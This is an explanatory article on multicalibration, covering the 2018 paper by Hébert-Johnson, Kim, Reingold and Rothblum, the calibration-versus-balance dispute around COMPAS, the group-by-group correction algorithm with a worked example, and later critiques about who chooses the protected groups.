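# Multicalibration: the 2018 paper "Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses" and what became of it

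## The dispute over fair risk scores and the definition the paper proposed

Multicalibration is a standard for algorithms that predict how likely a person is to do or undergo something, such as repaying a loan, committing another crime or developing a disease. It requires the predicted probabilities to be right on average within every group that a chosen class of simple computations can pick out, however many groups there are and however much they overlap. The computer scientists Úrsula Hébert-Johnson, Michael P. Kim and Omer Reingold of Stanford University and Guy N. Rothblum of the Weizmann Institute in Israel introduced it in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, which they posted on the preprint server arXiv in November 2017 and revised in March 2018. When Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2018) published the paper that July at the International Conference on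 Machine Learning (ICML), they added the word *Multicalibration* to the front of the title.

An algorithm can discriminate because its training data already favour some people over others, or because the analysis of sound data adds a bias, through carelessness or by design. "Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses" deals only with bias that the analysis adds, and takes the recorded outcomes as true.

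### Two ideas of a fair score

A predictor is a rule f that gives each individual i a number f(i) between 0 and 1, the estimated probability of some outcome. The paper compares f(i) with a true probability p*(i), the chance of the outcome for that individual given all the information available to the algorithm. Nobody observes p*. A lender's records, for example, show whether a customer repaid (1) or defaulted (0), but not how likely the customer was to repay.

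Calibration means that people can take the scores at face value. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example that if 100 people receive a score of 0.6, about 60 of them should have the outcome. For fairness between groups, the same must hold within each group. If, among defendants with a score of 0.6, 70% of one race and 50% of another reoffend, a judge who knows this has a reason to read the same score differently according to the defendant's race.

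Balance, as defined in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016), requires both groups to have the same average score among people who turn out to have the outcome, and also among people who turn out not to have it. The same autumn, *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed a closely related condition, equalized odds: among people with the same outcome, the prediction must not depend on group membership at all. For yes-or-no predictions, this means equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups.

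Both ideas already had public supporters. American courts use a program called COMPAS to score the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both races. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both claims were correct.

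She also showed why. Write p for the share of a group that reoffends, PPV for the share of its high-risk members who do, and FNR for the share of its reoffenders whom the score puts at low risk. The false positive rate, which is the share of non-reoffenders whom the score puts at high risk, then equals

p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

In the Broward County data, p was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If both groups have the same PPV and FNR, the formula gives a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

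Kleinberg and colleagues proved the corresponding theorem for scores. A predictor can satisfy calibration within groups and balance for both outcomes only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates (the share of members who have the outcome). In a group with base rate μ, calibration makes the average score equal to μ. Let a be the average score of members who have the outcome and b the average score of those who do not. Then μ = μa + (1 − μ)b, which rearranges to μ(1 − a) = (1 − μ)b. Balance requires a and b to be the same in both groups. If the groups have different base rates, the equation can hold in both only when a = 1 and b = 0, which is perfect prediction. Pleiss and colleagues give a geometric form of this proof.

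The conflict remains even if the requirements are loosened a little. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that approximate calibration and approximate balance are possible together only when the data are close to one of the two exceptional cases. Pleiss and colleagues kept calibration but relaxed balance, requiring only one error measure, such as the false positive rate, to be equal across groups. This is often feasible, but the best way to do it is to replace the scores of randomly chosen members of the group with the better predictions with that group's average, which Pleiss and colleagues themselves found unsatisfactory.

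Elzayn and Goldin (2026) turned the theorem into an equation in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*. If a predictor is calibrated on the population as a whole, a suitably weighted sum of its miscalibration between two groups and its imbalance equals its mean squared error times a number that depends only on how the groups divide between the two outcomes. They call this product the "total unfairness budget". For a given population, it shrinks only when the predictions become more accurate.

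The dispute predates COMPAS. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) traces it to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers studying educational and employment tests proposed several definitions of a fair test and found that they could not all hold at once.

### Why the authors sided with calibration

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues chose to build on calibration because it helps keep a predictor from understating the fitness of a whole group. They stress that their version, unlike many fairness conditions, does not conflict with accuracy. Balance can conflict with it. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.8 in one city and 0.2 in another, and a forecaster announces exactly these numbers. No forecast could be better given what anyone can know. Yet the forecasts are badly unbalanced, because on dry days they average 0.8 in the first city and 0.2 in the second, and the gap is just as wide on rainy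 days. With equally many days from each city, the mean squared error is 0.16 and Elzayn and Goldin's budget is 0.096, all of it imbalance. The forecaster could restore balance only by giving both cities the same forecast on average, so at least one city would get false forecasts.

So unequal error rates don't prove discrimination. They appear whenever outcomes are uncertain and base rates differ, even if the predictor makes the best possible use of the information. The example is persuasive partly because nobody disputes the readings of a rain gauge. Critics of calibration have stressed that arrest records are open to dispute.

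### What calibration on a few large groups misses

"Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses" chose calibration but argued that calibration in its usual form protects people poorly. For example, a lender may use a model to predict who will repay, and the members of a minority group S may be poorer on average than the majority. A training procedure that minimises the average error over all customers can do well by predicting accurately for the majority and giving every member of S the same low number. If that number is the group's average repayment rate, the model is perfectly calibrated on S, but the lender turns away the members of S who would have repaid and never collects the records that would show the mistake. A lender who wanted to exclude the group could do this deliberately and still pass an audit for calibration.

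The paper illustrates this with a toy case. Half the members of S have true probability 1, the other half have true probability 0, and all of them receive a score of 1/2. Exactly half of them have the outcome, so the scores are perfectly calibrated on S, even though each member's score is off by 1/2.

If the predictor must also be calibrated on the qualified half, it has to raise their scores from 1/2 to about 1, because their true probability is 1. The rest of S can't stay at 1/2, because then everyone in S who scores 1/2 would have true probability 0, which would break calibration on S. Their scores must fall to about 0, so requiring calibration on one more group corrects the scores of both halves.

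### Groups that a computation can find

A small sample is not enough to achieve calibration on every subgroup. The subgroups include each person taken alone and the set of all people whose scores are too low, so calibration on all of them means that f = p* everywhere, or very nearly. Most people never appear in the sample, and each person who does contributes a single 0 or 1, which cannot distinguish a probability of 0.5 from one of 0.9.

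Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine an auditor who checks a learning algorithm's predictor against new outcomes and finds a group that did better than its scores. The algorithm may have been "lazy" and overlooked potential that was visible in the data, or the group may have been lucky. An auditor who may search through all conceivable groups will always find lucky ones, so finding such a group doesn't by itself show that the algorithm was at fault. The paper's answer is that a predictor should be calibrated on every group that an efficient computation could have identified from the data at hand, and that nobody can fairly expect more. A group is "computationally identifiable", as the title puts it, if some rule from an agreed class can decide from a person's recorded features whether that person belongs to it.

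Individual fairness is at the opposite extreme from calibration on a few large groups. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), which Reingold also co-wrote, requires that similar individuals receive similar treatment. It assumes a metric d(x, y) that measures how different two people are for the task. A classifier M gives each person a probability distribution over decisions, and the distance between M(x) and M(y) may never exceed d(x, y). If two loan applicants are at distance 0.1, their chances of approval may differ by at most 0.1.

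This protects every pair of people, with no averaging. But somebody has to supply the metric, and Dwork and colleagues called justifying access to it "one of the most challenging aspects of our framework". They imagined that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it. Multicalibration needs no metric, only a sample of people with recorded outcomes. But if no group in the collection isolates a particular person, that person is protected only by averages over the larger groups he or she belongs to.

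### The definition in full

Let S be a group, and let its category S_v be the members of S who receive the score v. Let α be a small number, the permitted error. A predictor f is α-calibrated on S if there is a part T of S, containing at least a fraction 1 − α of S, such that for every score v

| v − average of p*(i) over the members of S_v that lie in T | ≤ α.

With α = 0.05 and a group S of 10,000 people, up to 500 may have scores that are wrong by any amount. Among the other 9,500, those who score 0.3 must have an average true probability between 0.25 and 0.35, and likewise for every other score. The definition allows this exemption because, if only three members of S receive a certain score, no sample of reasonable size can show whether that score is right.

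Let C be a collection of groups. The predictor f is α-multicalibrated on C if it is α-calibrated on every group S in C. (The conference version uses the term "(C, α)-multicalibrated".) The groups may overlap, and the same f must be calibrated on all of them, so a woman's score counts toward calibration in every group she belongs to.

If scores can take any value between 0 and 1, each person might be the only one with their score. The paper therefore divides the range into intervals of width λ and uses their midpoints as scores, so λ = 0.1 gives the ten scores 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95. With λ = α, rounding the scores of an α-multicalibrated predictor raises the permitted error from α to at most 2α.

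The paper also defines a weaker condition called multi-AE, for "accuracy in expectation". It requires only that, for each S in C, the average of f over S be within α of the average of p* over S. *Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) gave the condition its current name. Calibration implies it with error 2α, because the members in T contribute an average error of at most α and the exempt members can add at most another α.

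The converse fails, as a small example in the paper shows. Everyone in S has true probability 1/2, and the predictor gives half of them the score 1 and the other half the score 0. The average score is correct at 1/2, so multiaccuracy on S holds. But the people who score 1 have the outcome only half the time. Unlike the predictor in the toy case, which missed a real difference between people, this one gives different scores to people with the same true probability. Multiaccuracy would detect this error only if C contained one of the two halves, whereas calibration detects it using S alone, because it groups people by score.

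Kim and colleagues' version is also looser because it averages the error over the whole population instead of within the group. If a group makes up a tenth of the population, its average score can be off by as much as 10α.

How much the definition requires depends on C. If C contains only the whole population, the definition reduces to ordinary calibration, and if it contains every subset, it amounts to learning p*. In between, the paper suggests conjunctions of four attributes, such as women under 30 who rent their homes and work for themselves. Twenty yes-or-no attributes already yield 77,520 groups of this form, most of which nobody would think to list in an anti-discrimination policy. C could also contain the groups defined by small decision trees or, more broadly, every group whose membership a polynomial-size circuit can decide, which covers roughly any group that a feasible computation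 could identify.

A richer C gives a stronger guarantee but makes a suitable predictor harder to find, though the paper's algorithm works for any collection whose groups are large enough. The size requirement is unavoidable because a group can be so small that none of its members appear in the sample, which leaves no outcomes to check its scores against.

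## How the algorithm finds and corrects errors group by group

The true probabilities p* are calibrated on every group, so a multicalibrated predictor always exists. Learning p* itself is usually infeasible, but Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that an algorithm can find a multicalibrated predictor without doing so. The algorithm starts by giving everyone the same score, then corrects the errors it finds, one group at a time.

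### The procedure

Algorithm 3.2 in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* needs a permitted error α, an interval width λ, and a collection C of groups that each make up at least a share γ of the population.

1. Give everyone the score 1/2.
2. For each group S in C and each score interval of width λ, take the category of people in S whose current scores lie in that interval. Skip it if it contains less than a fraction αλ of S.
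3. Compare the category's average score with an estimate of its average true probability, based on recorded outcomes.
4. If the two are too far apart, add the difference to the score of everyone in the category. Scores that would leave the range stop at 0 or 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no category needs correcting. Then give everyone in an interval the average score of that interval.

There are 1/λ intervals, so the skipped categories together contain less than a fraction α of S, and the definition of calibration allows that much of S to be left out.

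In steps 3 and 4, the algorithm submits its average score as a guess to a routine with access to the data, called a "guess-and-check oracle" in the paper. If the guess is off by less than α/2, the routine only confirms it. If the guess is off by more than α, the routine returns an estimate accurate to within α/4. Between those two thresholds, it may do either. Because the routine returns a number only when the guess is wrong, the algorithm can reuse a single sample for many queries, though the sample must be larger than it would be for queries fixed in advance.

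When the loop ends, the average score in every category large enough to check is within α of the truth. The averaging in step 5 adds at most λ to this error, so a user who wants a total error of α can run the algorithm with both parameters set to α/2.

### A worked example

This example uses 100 people, the collection C = {S, T}, α = 0.05 and exact averages instead of estimates. The table shows the scores after each correction. The last row is the sum of the squared differences between score and true probability over all 100 people.

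| People | Number | True probability | Start | After 1st correction | After 2nd | After 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in S | 30 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| In both S and T | 30 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Only in T | 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| In neither | 20 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Summed squared error | | | 3.8 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

The 60 members of S have an average true probability of 0.6, so the first correction raises their scores from 0.5 to 0.6. T now has members at two scores. The scores of 0.5 are correct, but the 30 members at 0.6, who are also in S, have a true probability of 0.8, so the second correction raises them to 0.8. S is then miscalibrated again, because its only members still at 0.6 are the 30 people outside T, whose true probability is 0.4. The third correction lowers them to 0.4, and every category of S and T is then correct.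 Starting with T instead takes four corrections and leads to the same scores.

The overlap of S and T is not in C, yet its members end up with their own correct score. The algorithm found them because they were the members of T who had a score of 0.6.

The remaining error of 0.8 comes entirely from the 20 people in neither group. They keep the score 0.5 although their true probability is 0.3, because no group in C contains them. Adding the whole population to C reduces this error but doesn't remove it. The 40 people at 0.5 have an average true probability of 0.4, so they all move to 0.4, and a further correction for T returns its 20 members to 0.5. The people in neither group now share the score 0.4 with the 30 who are only in S. Together these 50 have an average true probability of 0.36, which is within the permitted error, so the algorithm can stop. The scores of the 20 people in neither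 group are still 0.1 too high, and the summed error is 0.2.

The example also shows how much weaker multiaccuracy is. The paper's algorithm for multiaccuracy works the same way, but it always shifts the scores of everyone in a group, whatever those scores are. Here it raises the scores in S by 0.1, then raises those in T by 0.12, then lowers those in S by 0.06. It then stops because the average score of each group is within 0.05 of the truth. The people only in S now have a score of 0.54, those in both groups 0.66 and those only in T 0.62. The summed error is about 2.26, compared with 0.8 for multicalibration on the same two groups.

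### Why the corrections come to an end

The process eventually stops, even though one correction can undo another, as the second one did for S. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* proves this in Lemma 3.6 by showing that the summed squared error falls at every correction.

Consider a category of m people whose average true probability exceeds their average score by ν (a negative number if the scores are too high). Adding δ to each of their scores lowers the summed squared error by

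m(2νδ − δ²) = m(ν² − (ν − δ)²).

With exact averages, δ equals ν and the sum falls by mν². The first correction in the example lowers it by 60 × 0.1² = 0.6, as the table shows. With estimates, δ can miss ν by up to α/4, but the algorithm makes a correction only if ν is at least α/2 in size, so the sum falls by at least m(α²/4 − α²/16) = 3mα²/16. The lemma gives a smaller bound, mα²/16, which is also valid, because the paper's algebra includes a term that should cancel. Stopping a score at 0 or 1 can only bring it closer to the true probability, which is also between 0 and 1.

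In a population of N people, every category that the algorithm corrects has at least αλγN members, so each correction lowers the sum by at least α³λγN/16. The sum starts at no more than N and can't fall below 0, so the algorithm makes at most 16/(α³λγ) corrections. This is O(1/(α³λγ)), or O(1/(α⁴γ)) if λ = α.

This bound is very loose because it assumes that every correction changes the smallest permitted category by the smallest permitted amount. With α = λ = 0.05 and γ = 1/2, it allows about five million corrections in the example, where three were enough. However, the bound does not depend on the number of groups in C. It is the same for a billion groups as for ten with the same γ, although searching a billion groups for the next error takes far longer.

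Later versions simplified the procedure. The one in *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) always corrects the category with the largest squared error weighted by its share of the population, and it stops within 4/α² rounds. The bound no longer contains γ because the error measure now weights each category's error by its share of the whole population. As a result, a group that makes up 1% of the population meets the standard at α = 0.05 however wrong its scores are.

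### The finished predictor as a list of corrections

The bound on corrections also limits how complicated the finished predictor can be. Someone who wants to score a new person needs only the list of corrections, in order. In the example the list has three entries:

- if the person is in S and has a score of 0.5, add 0.1;
- if the person is in T and has a score of 0.6, add 0.2;
- if the person is in S and has a score of 0.6, subtract 0.2.

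A new person in both groups starts at 0.5, moves to 0.6 and then to 0.8, and the third entry no longer applies. The experiments in *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) store and apply the corrections this way. The original pseudocode omits this detail.

Theorem 1 of the 2018 paper states the same point in terms of circuits. A circuit is a fixed network of elementary logical operations, and its size is the number of operations. Suppose each group in C has a circuit of size s that decides membership in it. Each correction adds one block to the predictor. The block tests for group membership and checks whether the current score lies in the right interval, and if both tests succeed, it adds a stored number to the score. With O(1/α⁴γ) blocks, the predictor has size O(s/α⁴γ).

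The theorem holds for any p*, however complex. Even if no feasible computation could reproduce the true probabilities, there is a compact predictor that is calibrated on every group in C, so multicalibration can be possible where learning p* is not. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2023), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, relate the result to a theorem that Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Vadhan proved in 2009, before anyone applied such ideas to fairness. That theorem gives compact predictors that satisfy what is now called multiaccuracy. The 2023 paper treats multicalibration as a stronger form of multiaccuracy and uses it to derive sharper versions of several classical results, including one about functions that are hard to compute on average.

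### Letting a learning algorithm do the search

The procedure so far checks every group in C on each pass. This may be feasible when C contains conjunctions of four attributes, but it usually isn't when C contains all small decision trees. Theorem 4.2 of *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* replaces the search with a weak agnostic learner, which receives people with labels between −1 and 1. Each group is represented by a rule that gives its members 1 and everyone else −1. If the product of some group's rule and the labels averages more than ρ, the learner must return a rule h, with values between −1 and 1, whose product with the labels averages more than a smaller number τ.

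The algorithm looks for errors in one score interval at a time. It first checks whether the scores in the interval are calibrated overall, and shifts them all if they are not. It then labels each person in the interval with half the residual, (outcome − score)/2, and everyone else with 0. If a group has enough members in the interval and their scores are too low by α on average, the rule that defines the group correlates with these labels. If their scores are too high, the rule correlates with the negated labels, so the algorithm tries both.

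In the example, after the first correction all 60 members of S have the score 0.6. The average label is −0.1 for the 30 people only in S and 0.1 for the 30 who are also in T. The product of T's rule and the labels averages (30 × 0.1 + 30 × 0.1)/100 = 0.06 over the population, so there is a correlation for the learner to find. Suppose it returns T's rule as h. Adding 0.2 × h to the scores in this interval moves the overlap to 0.8 and the people only in S to 0.4, which has the same effect as the second and third corrections combined.

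The learner may also return a rule h that is not a group in C. If T consists of people who rent their homes, h might be a graded function of age and postcode that roughly tracks renting. The algorithm can still use h, because the termination argument requires only that each correction bring the scores closer to p*. Any rule that correlates with the residuals does this if the step is small enough. Each such step lowers the summed squared error by an amount of order τ²N, so the algorithm takes at most on the order of 1/τ² steps.

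With a fast learner for C, the running time no longer grows in proportion to the number of groups. But the theorem requires a sensitive learner, with ρ no larger than α²λγ/2, which is about 0.00003 for α = λ = 0.05 and γ = 1/2. Fast learners of this kind exist only for some classes, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also proved that the search is as hard as weak agnostic learning.

The procedure resembles boosting, a standard technique that combines many weak prediction rules, each trained on the errors left by the earlier ones. The resemblance is closest for multiaccuracy. Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Low-Degree Multicalibration* that a weighted sum of simple rules, fitted by ordinary loss minimisation, is enough for multiaccuracy, whereas the multicalibration algorithm must also combine the rules with tests of the current score. Multiaccuracy takes on the order of 1/ε²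 calls to the learner for a permitted error ε, according to Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) in *Agnostic Learning by Imitating*.

Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues (2023), in *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression*, made the link to boosting more direct. Their algorithm groups people by their current score, fits an ordinary regression to the outcomes in each group, replaces the scores with the regression's predictions and rounds them. It repeats this until the squared error stops falling. They proved that, for suitable classes of models, a predictor is multicalibrated exactly when no model in the class can lower the squared error among people who share a score. Practitioners can therefore use standard regression software instead of a specialised learner.

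All these versions of multicalibration sort the scores into intervals again in every round, which makes the result sensitive to the width λ. Narrow intervals contain too few people for reliable estimates, and wide ones treat different scores as the same. A later boosting method, *MCGrad* (2025), instead passes the current score to the next round as one more feature of the person. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, analysed this approach and proved that rounding the scores once at the end suffices if the rules in each round are rich enough to make different corrections at different scores. They note that this doesn't remove the difficulty the intervals caused, because richer rules are harder to learn.

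### What the corrections do to accuracy

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* addresses what an organisation might lose by making an already accurate model multicalibrated. The method uses the old model's scores to define groups. For example, everyone the old model scored between 0.25 and 0.35 forms one group, and the algorithm adds every such group to C.

Suppose the old model gave everyone in a band the score 0.3, and the new predictor gives half of them 0.2 and the other half 0.4. If the new predictor is perfectly calibrated on the band, the outcomes in the two halves average 0.2 and 0.4. The mean squared error in the band falls by the square of the change, 0.1² = 0.01. Under perfect calibration, every change reduces the error, and larger changes reduce it more.

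Approximate calibration weakens this. By Lemma 5.2, the mean squared error falls by at least the mean squared change in the scores minus (4α + λ). The error may therefore rise if the scores hardly change, but by no more than 4α + λ. Theorem 5.1 sets λ = α and allows another α for bands too small to calibrate, for a total of 6α. If C includes the bands of a whole class of models, the new predictor's error is at most 6α above that of the best model in the class. The paper describes this as fairness "at essentially no cost" to accuracy.

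For realistic values of α, the bounds guarantee much less than that. At α = 0.05, the theorem allows the mean squared error to rise by 0.3. Always predicting 1/2 gives a mean squared error against p* of at most 0.25, because no true probability is more than 1/2 away, so the theorem permits the post-processed model to be worse than a constant. The lemma is no more useful, because at α = λ = 0.05 it guarantees an improvement only when the mean squared change exceeds 0.25, so scores must typically move by more than half the scale. The theorem's 6α allowance drops below 0.25 only when α is under about 0.04. To keep it at 0.01, α would have to be 1/600, and the bound on the number of corrections, which grows as 1/α⁴, would then be 810,000 times as large as at 0.05.

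If the algorithm starts from an existing model's scores instead of 1/2, the termination argument shows that every correction lowers the squared error, and only the averaging at the end can raise it again slightly. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) likewise describes the 2018 result as post-processing that only decreases the squared error but makes the model more complex. Theorem 5.1 gives a weaker guarantee for this use, but it covers any predictor that is calibrated on the existing model's bands, however it was obtained.

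Both guarantees assume the old model is fixed, but the outcomes used to correct it could have been used to train a better one. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon cite experiments by Hansen and colleagues that compared these two uses of data. On some benchmark tasks, models that used all the data for training and ordinary calibration were better multicalibrated than models trained with part of the data set aside for post-processing.

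## Who chooses the groups, and whether calibrated scores are fair ones

Multicalibration's guarantees depend on two things people supply, the collection C and the recorded outcomes. If C leaves out a group, people in that group may get bad scores without anyone noticing. If an injustice shaped the outcomes, accurate predictions will reproduce it.

### The authors' case and its limits

Work on fairness between groups usually starts from a list of sensitive traits such as race or sex. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues protect any group that a rule in the chosen class can pick out, whether or not the rule uses such a trait. They see not needing sensitive traits as a side benefit, because special treatment based on them can be illegal.

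Their example of a good use is a genomics company that tells customers how likely they are to develop certain genetic disorders. Tay-Sachs disease is rare in the general population but much more common among Ashkenazi Jews. Lowering the scores of Ashkenazi customers to equalise error rates would falsely reassure them. The company also shouldn't base its predictions on Ashkenazi ancestry alone. Multicalibration requires accurate predictions within both populations, even if the false positive rate is then higher among Ashkenazi customers.

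This example favours calibration because the difference in rates is biological and customers gain nothing from a score that is too low. In lending, however, an applicant with a bad score does not get the loan, and past discrimination may have caused the difference in repayment rates.

"Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses" concedes as much when it returns to its mortgage example. The lender may have too few examples to learn from because few members of the minority group S received loans in the past. It may also have recorded too little to tell the qualified members of S from the rest. If it knows only who belongs to S, it can't do better than give everyone in S the same score. Even if the lender had unlimited data, salaries in S might be low because of historical discrimination, and preferential treatment might be justified. Supporters of balance could then answer "yes,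 and purposely so!" to the complaint that it conflicts with the true probabilities.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore present multicalibration as one safeguard among several. They suggest first making a predictor multicalibrated and then applying a deliberate correction, such as the one Hardt and colleagues designed for equalized odds. They leave the details to later research.

### Accurate predictions of the wrong outcome

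Predicting a badly chosen outcome can do as much harm as using biased records. Health systems often use algorithms to select patients for extra care. These algorithms are meant to find the people who will need care, but they often predict future costs instead. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* explains that this is unfair because Black patients are less likely to seek or receive care, so their costs are typically lower.

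Multicalibration can make this problem worse. Suppose two equally large groups of patients are equally ill, but 80% of the first group and only 50% of the second will have high costs, because the second has poorer access to care. A model that ignores group membership gives everyone a score of 0.65, and a programme with a cutoff of 0.6 admits them all. Adding the second group to C makes the scores predict costs more accurately, but it lowers that group's scores to 0.5, so the programme rejects patients who are as ill as those it admits.

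Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, describes a similar case in hiring. A company counts employees as successful if they stay four years and are promoted at least once, but it has hardly ever promoted Asian women. A predictor trained on its records could be calibrated on every group and still rank Asian women last.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They cite an objection by Kilbertus and colleagues that fairness conditions using only features, predictions and outcomes can't show how the outcomes came about. The objection applies to balance as well as calibration.

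### Parity on many groups

Michael Kearns, Seth Neel, Aaron Roth and Zhiwei Steven Wu independently set out to protect many overlapping subgroups at about the same time. They extended balance and statistical parity instead of calibration. Statistical parity requires every group to receive favourable decisions at the same rate.

Their motivating example, which Kong quotes, is a classifier that approves only Black men and white women. It approves half of all men, half of all women, half of all Black people and half of all white people, so it passes separate parity checks on race and gender, yet it rejects every Black woman. Kearns and colleagues called this "fairness gerrymandering".

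Calibration compares predictions with outcomes, so it gives a different result for this example. If all four combinations of race and gender have the same true probability of 1/2, scores of 1 and 0 already fail calibration on the population as a whole. If instead all Black men and white women had the outcome and no one else did, the same scores would be multicalibrated, however unequal the approval rates.

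Requiring calibration on more groups never forces a predictor away from the true probabilities p*, because p* is calibrated on every group, but adding parity or balance requirements can. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* gives an example from Dwork and colleagues in which the strongest students of one population apply to study engineering and those of another apply to study business. Even if p* is balanced between the two populations overall, it need not be balanced among the business applicants alone. Enforcing balance within each subject would be unfair to qualified applicants from both populations.

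Kearns and colleagues also relied on agnostic learning to find groups that violate their condition. "Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses" says that different situations call for different protections, and doesn't claim that calibration should always take priority.

### People outside the collection

The guarantee covers only the groups in C, which is why the 20 people in neither group of the worked example could keep scores that were too high. No theorem shows which groups C should contain, and the algorithm works just as well for groups defined by shoe size as for groups protected by civil rights law. A company could pick groups on which its model already performs well and truthfully say that the model is multicalibrated.

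Höltgen and Williamson (2023), in *On the Richness of Calibration*, examined the choices behind calibration scores and concluded that there is no "correct" way to group people. They argue that any claim of calibration is relative to a grouping, so whoever makes the claim should disclose the grouping.

Höltgen and Williamson also point out that fairness depends on the direction of an error. Suppose a lender's model overstates the risk of default by 0.05 in one group and understates it by 0.05 in another. The model meets the standard for both groups at α = 0.05, but the first group is at a disadvantage of 0.1 relative to the second. They therefore propose fairness scores that measure how much the signed errors differ between groups.

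*On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) connects the choice of groups to the reference class problem in philosophy. A 50-year-old nurse who smokes belongs to the groups of 50-year-olds, nurses and smokers, and each may have a different rate of heart disease. The problem is deciding which rate is her probability. Multicalibration avoids choosing one by requiring scores to be right on average in all three groups at once, but someone still has to decide which groups to include.

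"Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses" makes C, the collection of groups, as large as computation allows, so that nobody has to draw up a list. This removes much of the discretion, but people still decide which features to record, which class of rules to use to define groups and how small a group may be.

Kong argues that any such stopping point is arbitrary. With 30 yes-or-no attributes there are more than a billion combinations (2³⁰), and many of them contain hardly anyone. Researchers who keep dividing groups end up with individuals, but if they stop at groups large enough for reliable statistics, they may exclude people who are rare in the data because of the oppression the method is supposed to address. Kong calls stopping there another form of gerrymandering, and names Hébert-Johnson and colleagues among those who do it.

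Kong mainly criticizes parity, and only half of her dilemma applies fully to multicalibration. Parity between individuals would mean treating everyone alike, whatever their race or gender, which doesn't help women of colour in particular. Calibration on ever smaller groups approaches the true probabilities, which is a sensible goal even if no sample is large enough to reach it. Her objection to stopping at a minimum group size is harder to answer. The minimum follows from the limits of the evidence, but if a lender has rarely lent to a group, it caused the lack of evidence itself.

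Some groups are missing from the data. Kong cites Sasha Costanza-Chock's account of airport body scanners, whose operators must press a button for "male" or "female" before each scan. A nonbinary traveller triggers an alarm either way. Nobody can check the false alarm rate for nonbinary travellers if the system has no such category.

The choice of groups also affects how much multicalibration reduces calibration error. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* applied multicalibration to models that predict whether an emergency patient will be admitted to hospital. In one version C contained groups defined by a single trait, such as women or Asian patients, and in another, combinations of traits, such as Asian women. On 160,016 visits from the hospital database MIMIC-IV, the average calibration error across the combined groups was 0.083 without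 correction, 0.074 with single-trait groups and 0.065 with combinations. At a children's hospital in Boston the figures were 0.111, 0.086 and 0.080. Overall accuracy hardly changed.

For American Indian or Alaska Native men, who made up 0.1% of the MIMIC-IV patients, the error fell from 0.119 with single-trait groups to 0.097 with combinations. Both estimates have wide margins of error because the group is so small. The study left out combinations below 0.1% of the population.

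### When nobody has recorded the groups

A company may want to protect a group but not know who belongs to it, for example because it never asked customers about their race. It can guess membership from other data, such as surnames and addresses. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) shows how to use such guesses to calculate an upper limit on a model's error on the true groups, and that correcting the model on the guessed groups lowers this limit.

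A simple version of the argument averages the error over the whole population, as Kim and colleagues' definition of multiaccuracy does. No individual score can be off by more than 1, so if the guesses about group membership are wrong for 2% of the population, the error on the true group can exceed the error on the guessed group by at most 0.02. But if the true group is a tenth of the population, its average score could be off by 0.2, even if the model is perfect on the guessed group. So the guesses must be very good to protect a small group, and someone must know how often they are wrong.

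### Whether ordinary training is enough

A practical objection is that a well-trained model may already be close to multicalibrated. Correcting a miscalibrated group lowers the squared error, so if training has made every such improvement, no group is left badly miscalibrated. Theorists have proved versions of this for neural networks, but only for an idealised training procedure.

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran the first broad test of multicalibration algorithms in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*. They used two text datasets, two image datasets and five tabular datasets on subjects such as income, credit default and medical spending. Their models ranged from decision trees to fine-tuned language models with 90 million parameters. They compared ordinary training alone with ordinary training followed by either a standard calibration method or a multicalibration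 algorithm. The standard methods included Platt scaling, which adjusts all scores with one smooth curve, and isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function. Neither uses information about groups.

Hansen and colleagues tested the original 2018 multicalibration algorithm and a newer family by Haghtalab and colleagues. They ran the algorithms more than 45,000 times with different settings and measured the calibration error of the worst group. On the tabular data, the algorithms did not improve on simple neural networks trained in the ordinary way. They helped more with models that were poorly calibrated to begin with and with large image and language models. They were very sensitive to their settings. Platt scaling or isotonic regression sometimes did nearly as well, with far less computation and no settings to choose.

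These results cover fewer than 15 groups per dataset, which Hansen and colleagues defined by features that practitioners might consider sensitive. They deliberately left out groups constructed from a model's mistakes, such as all the people it misclassifies. The protection promised in the 2018 paper extends to far more groups, and the experiments don't test whether it holds for them.

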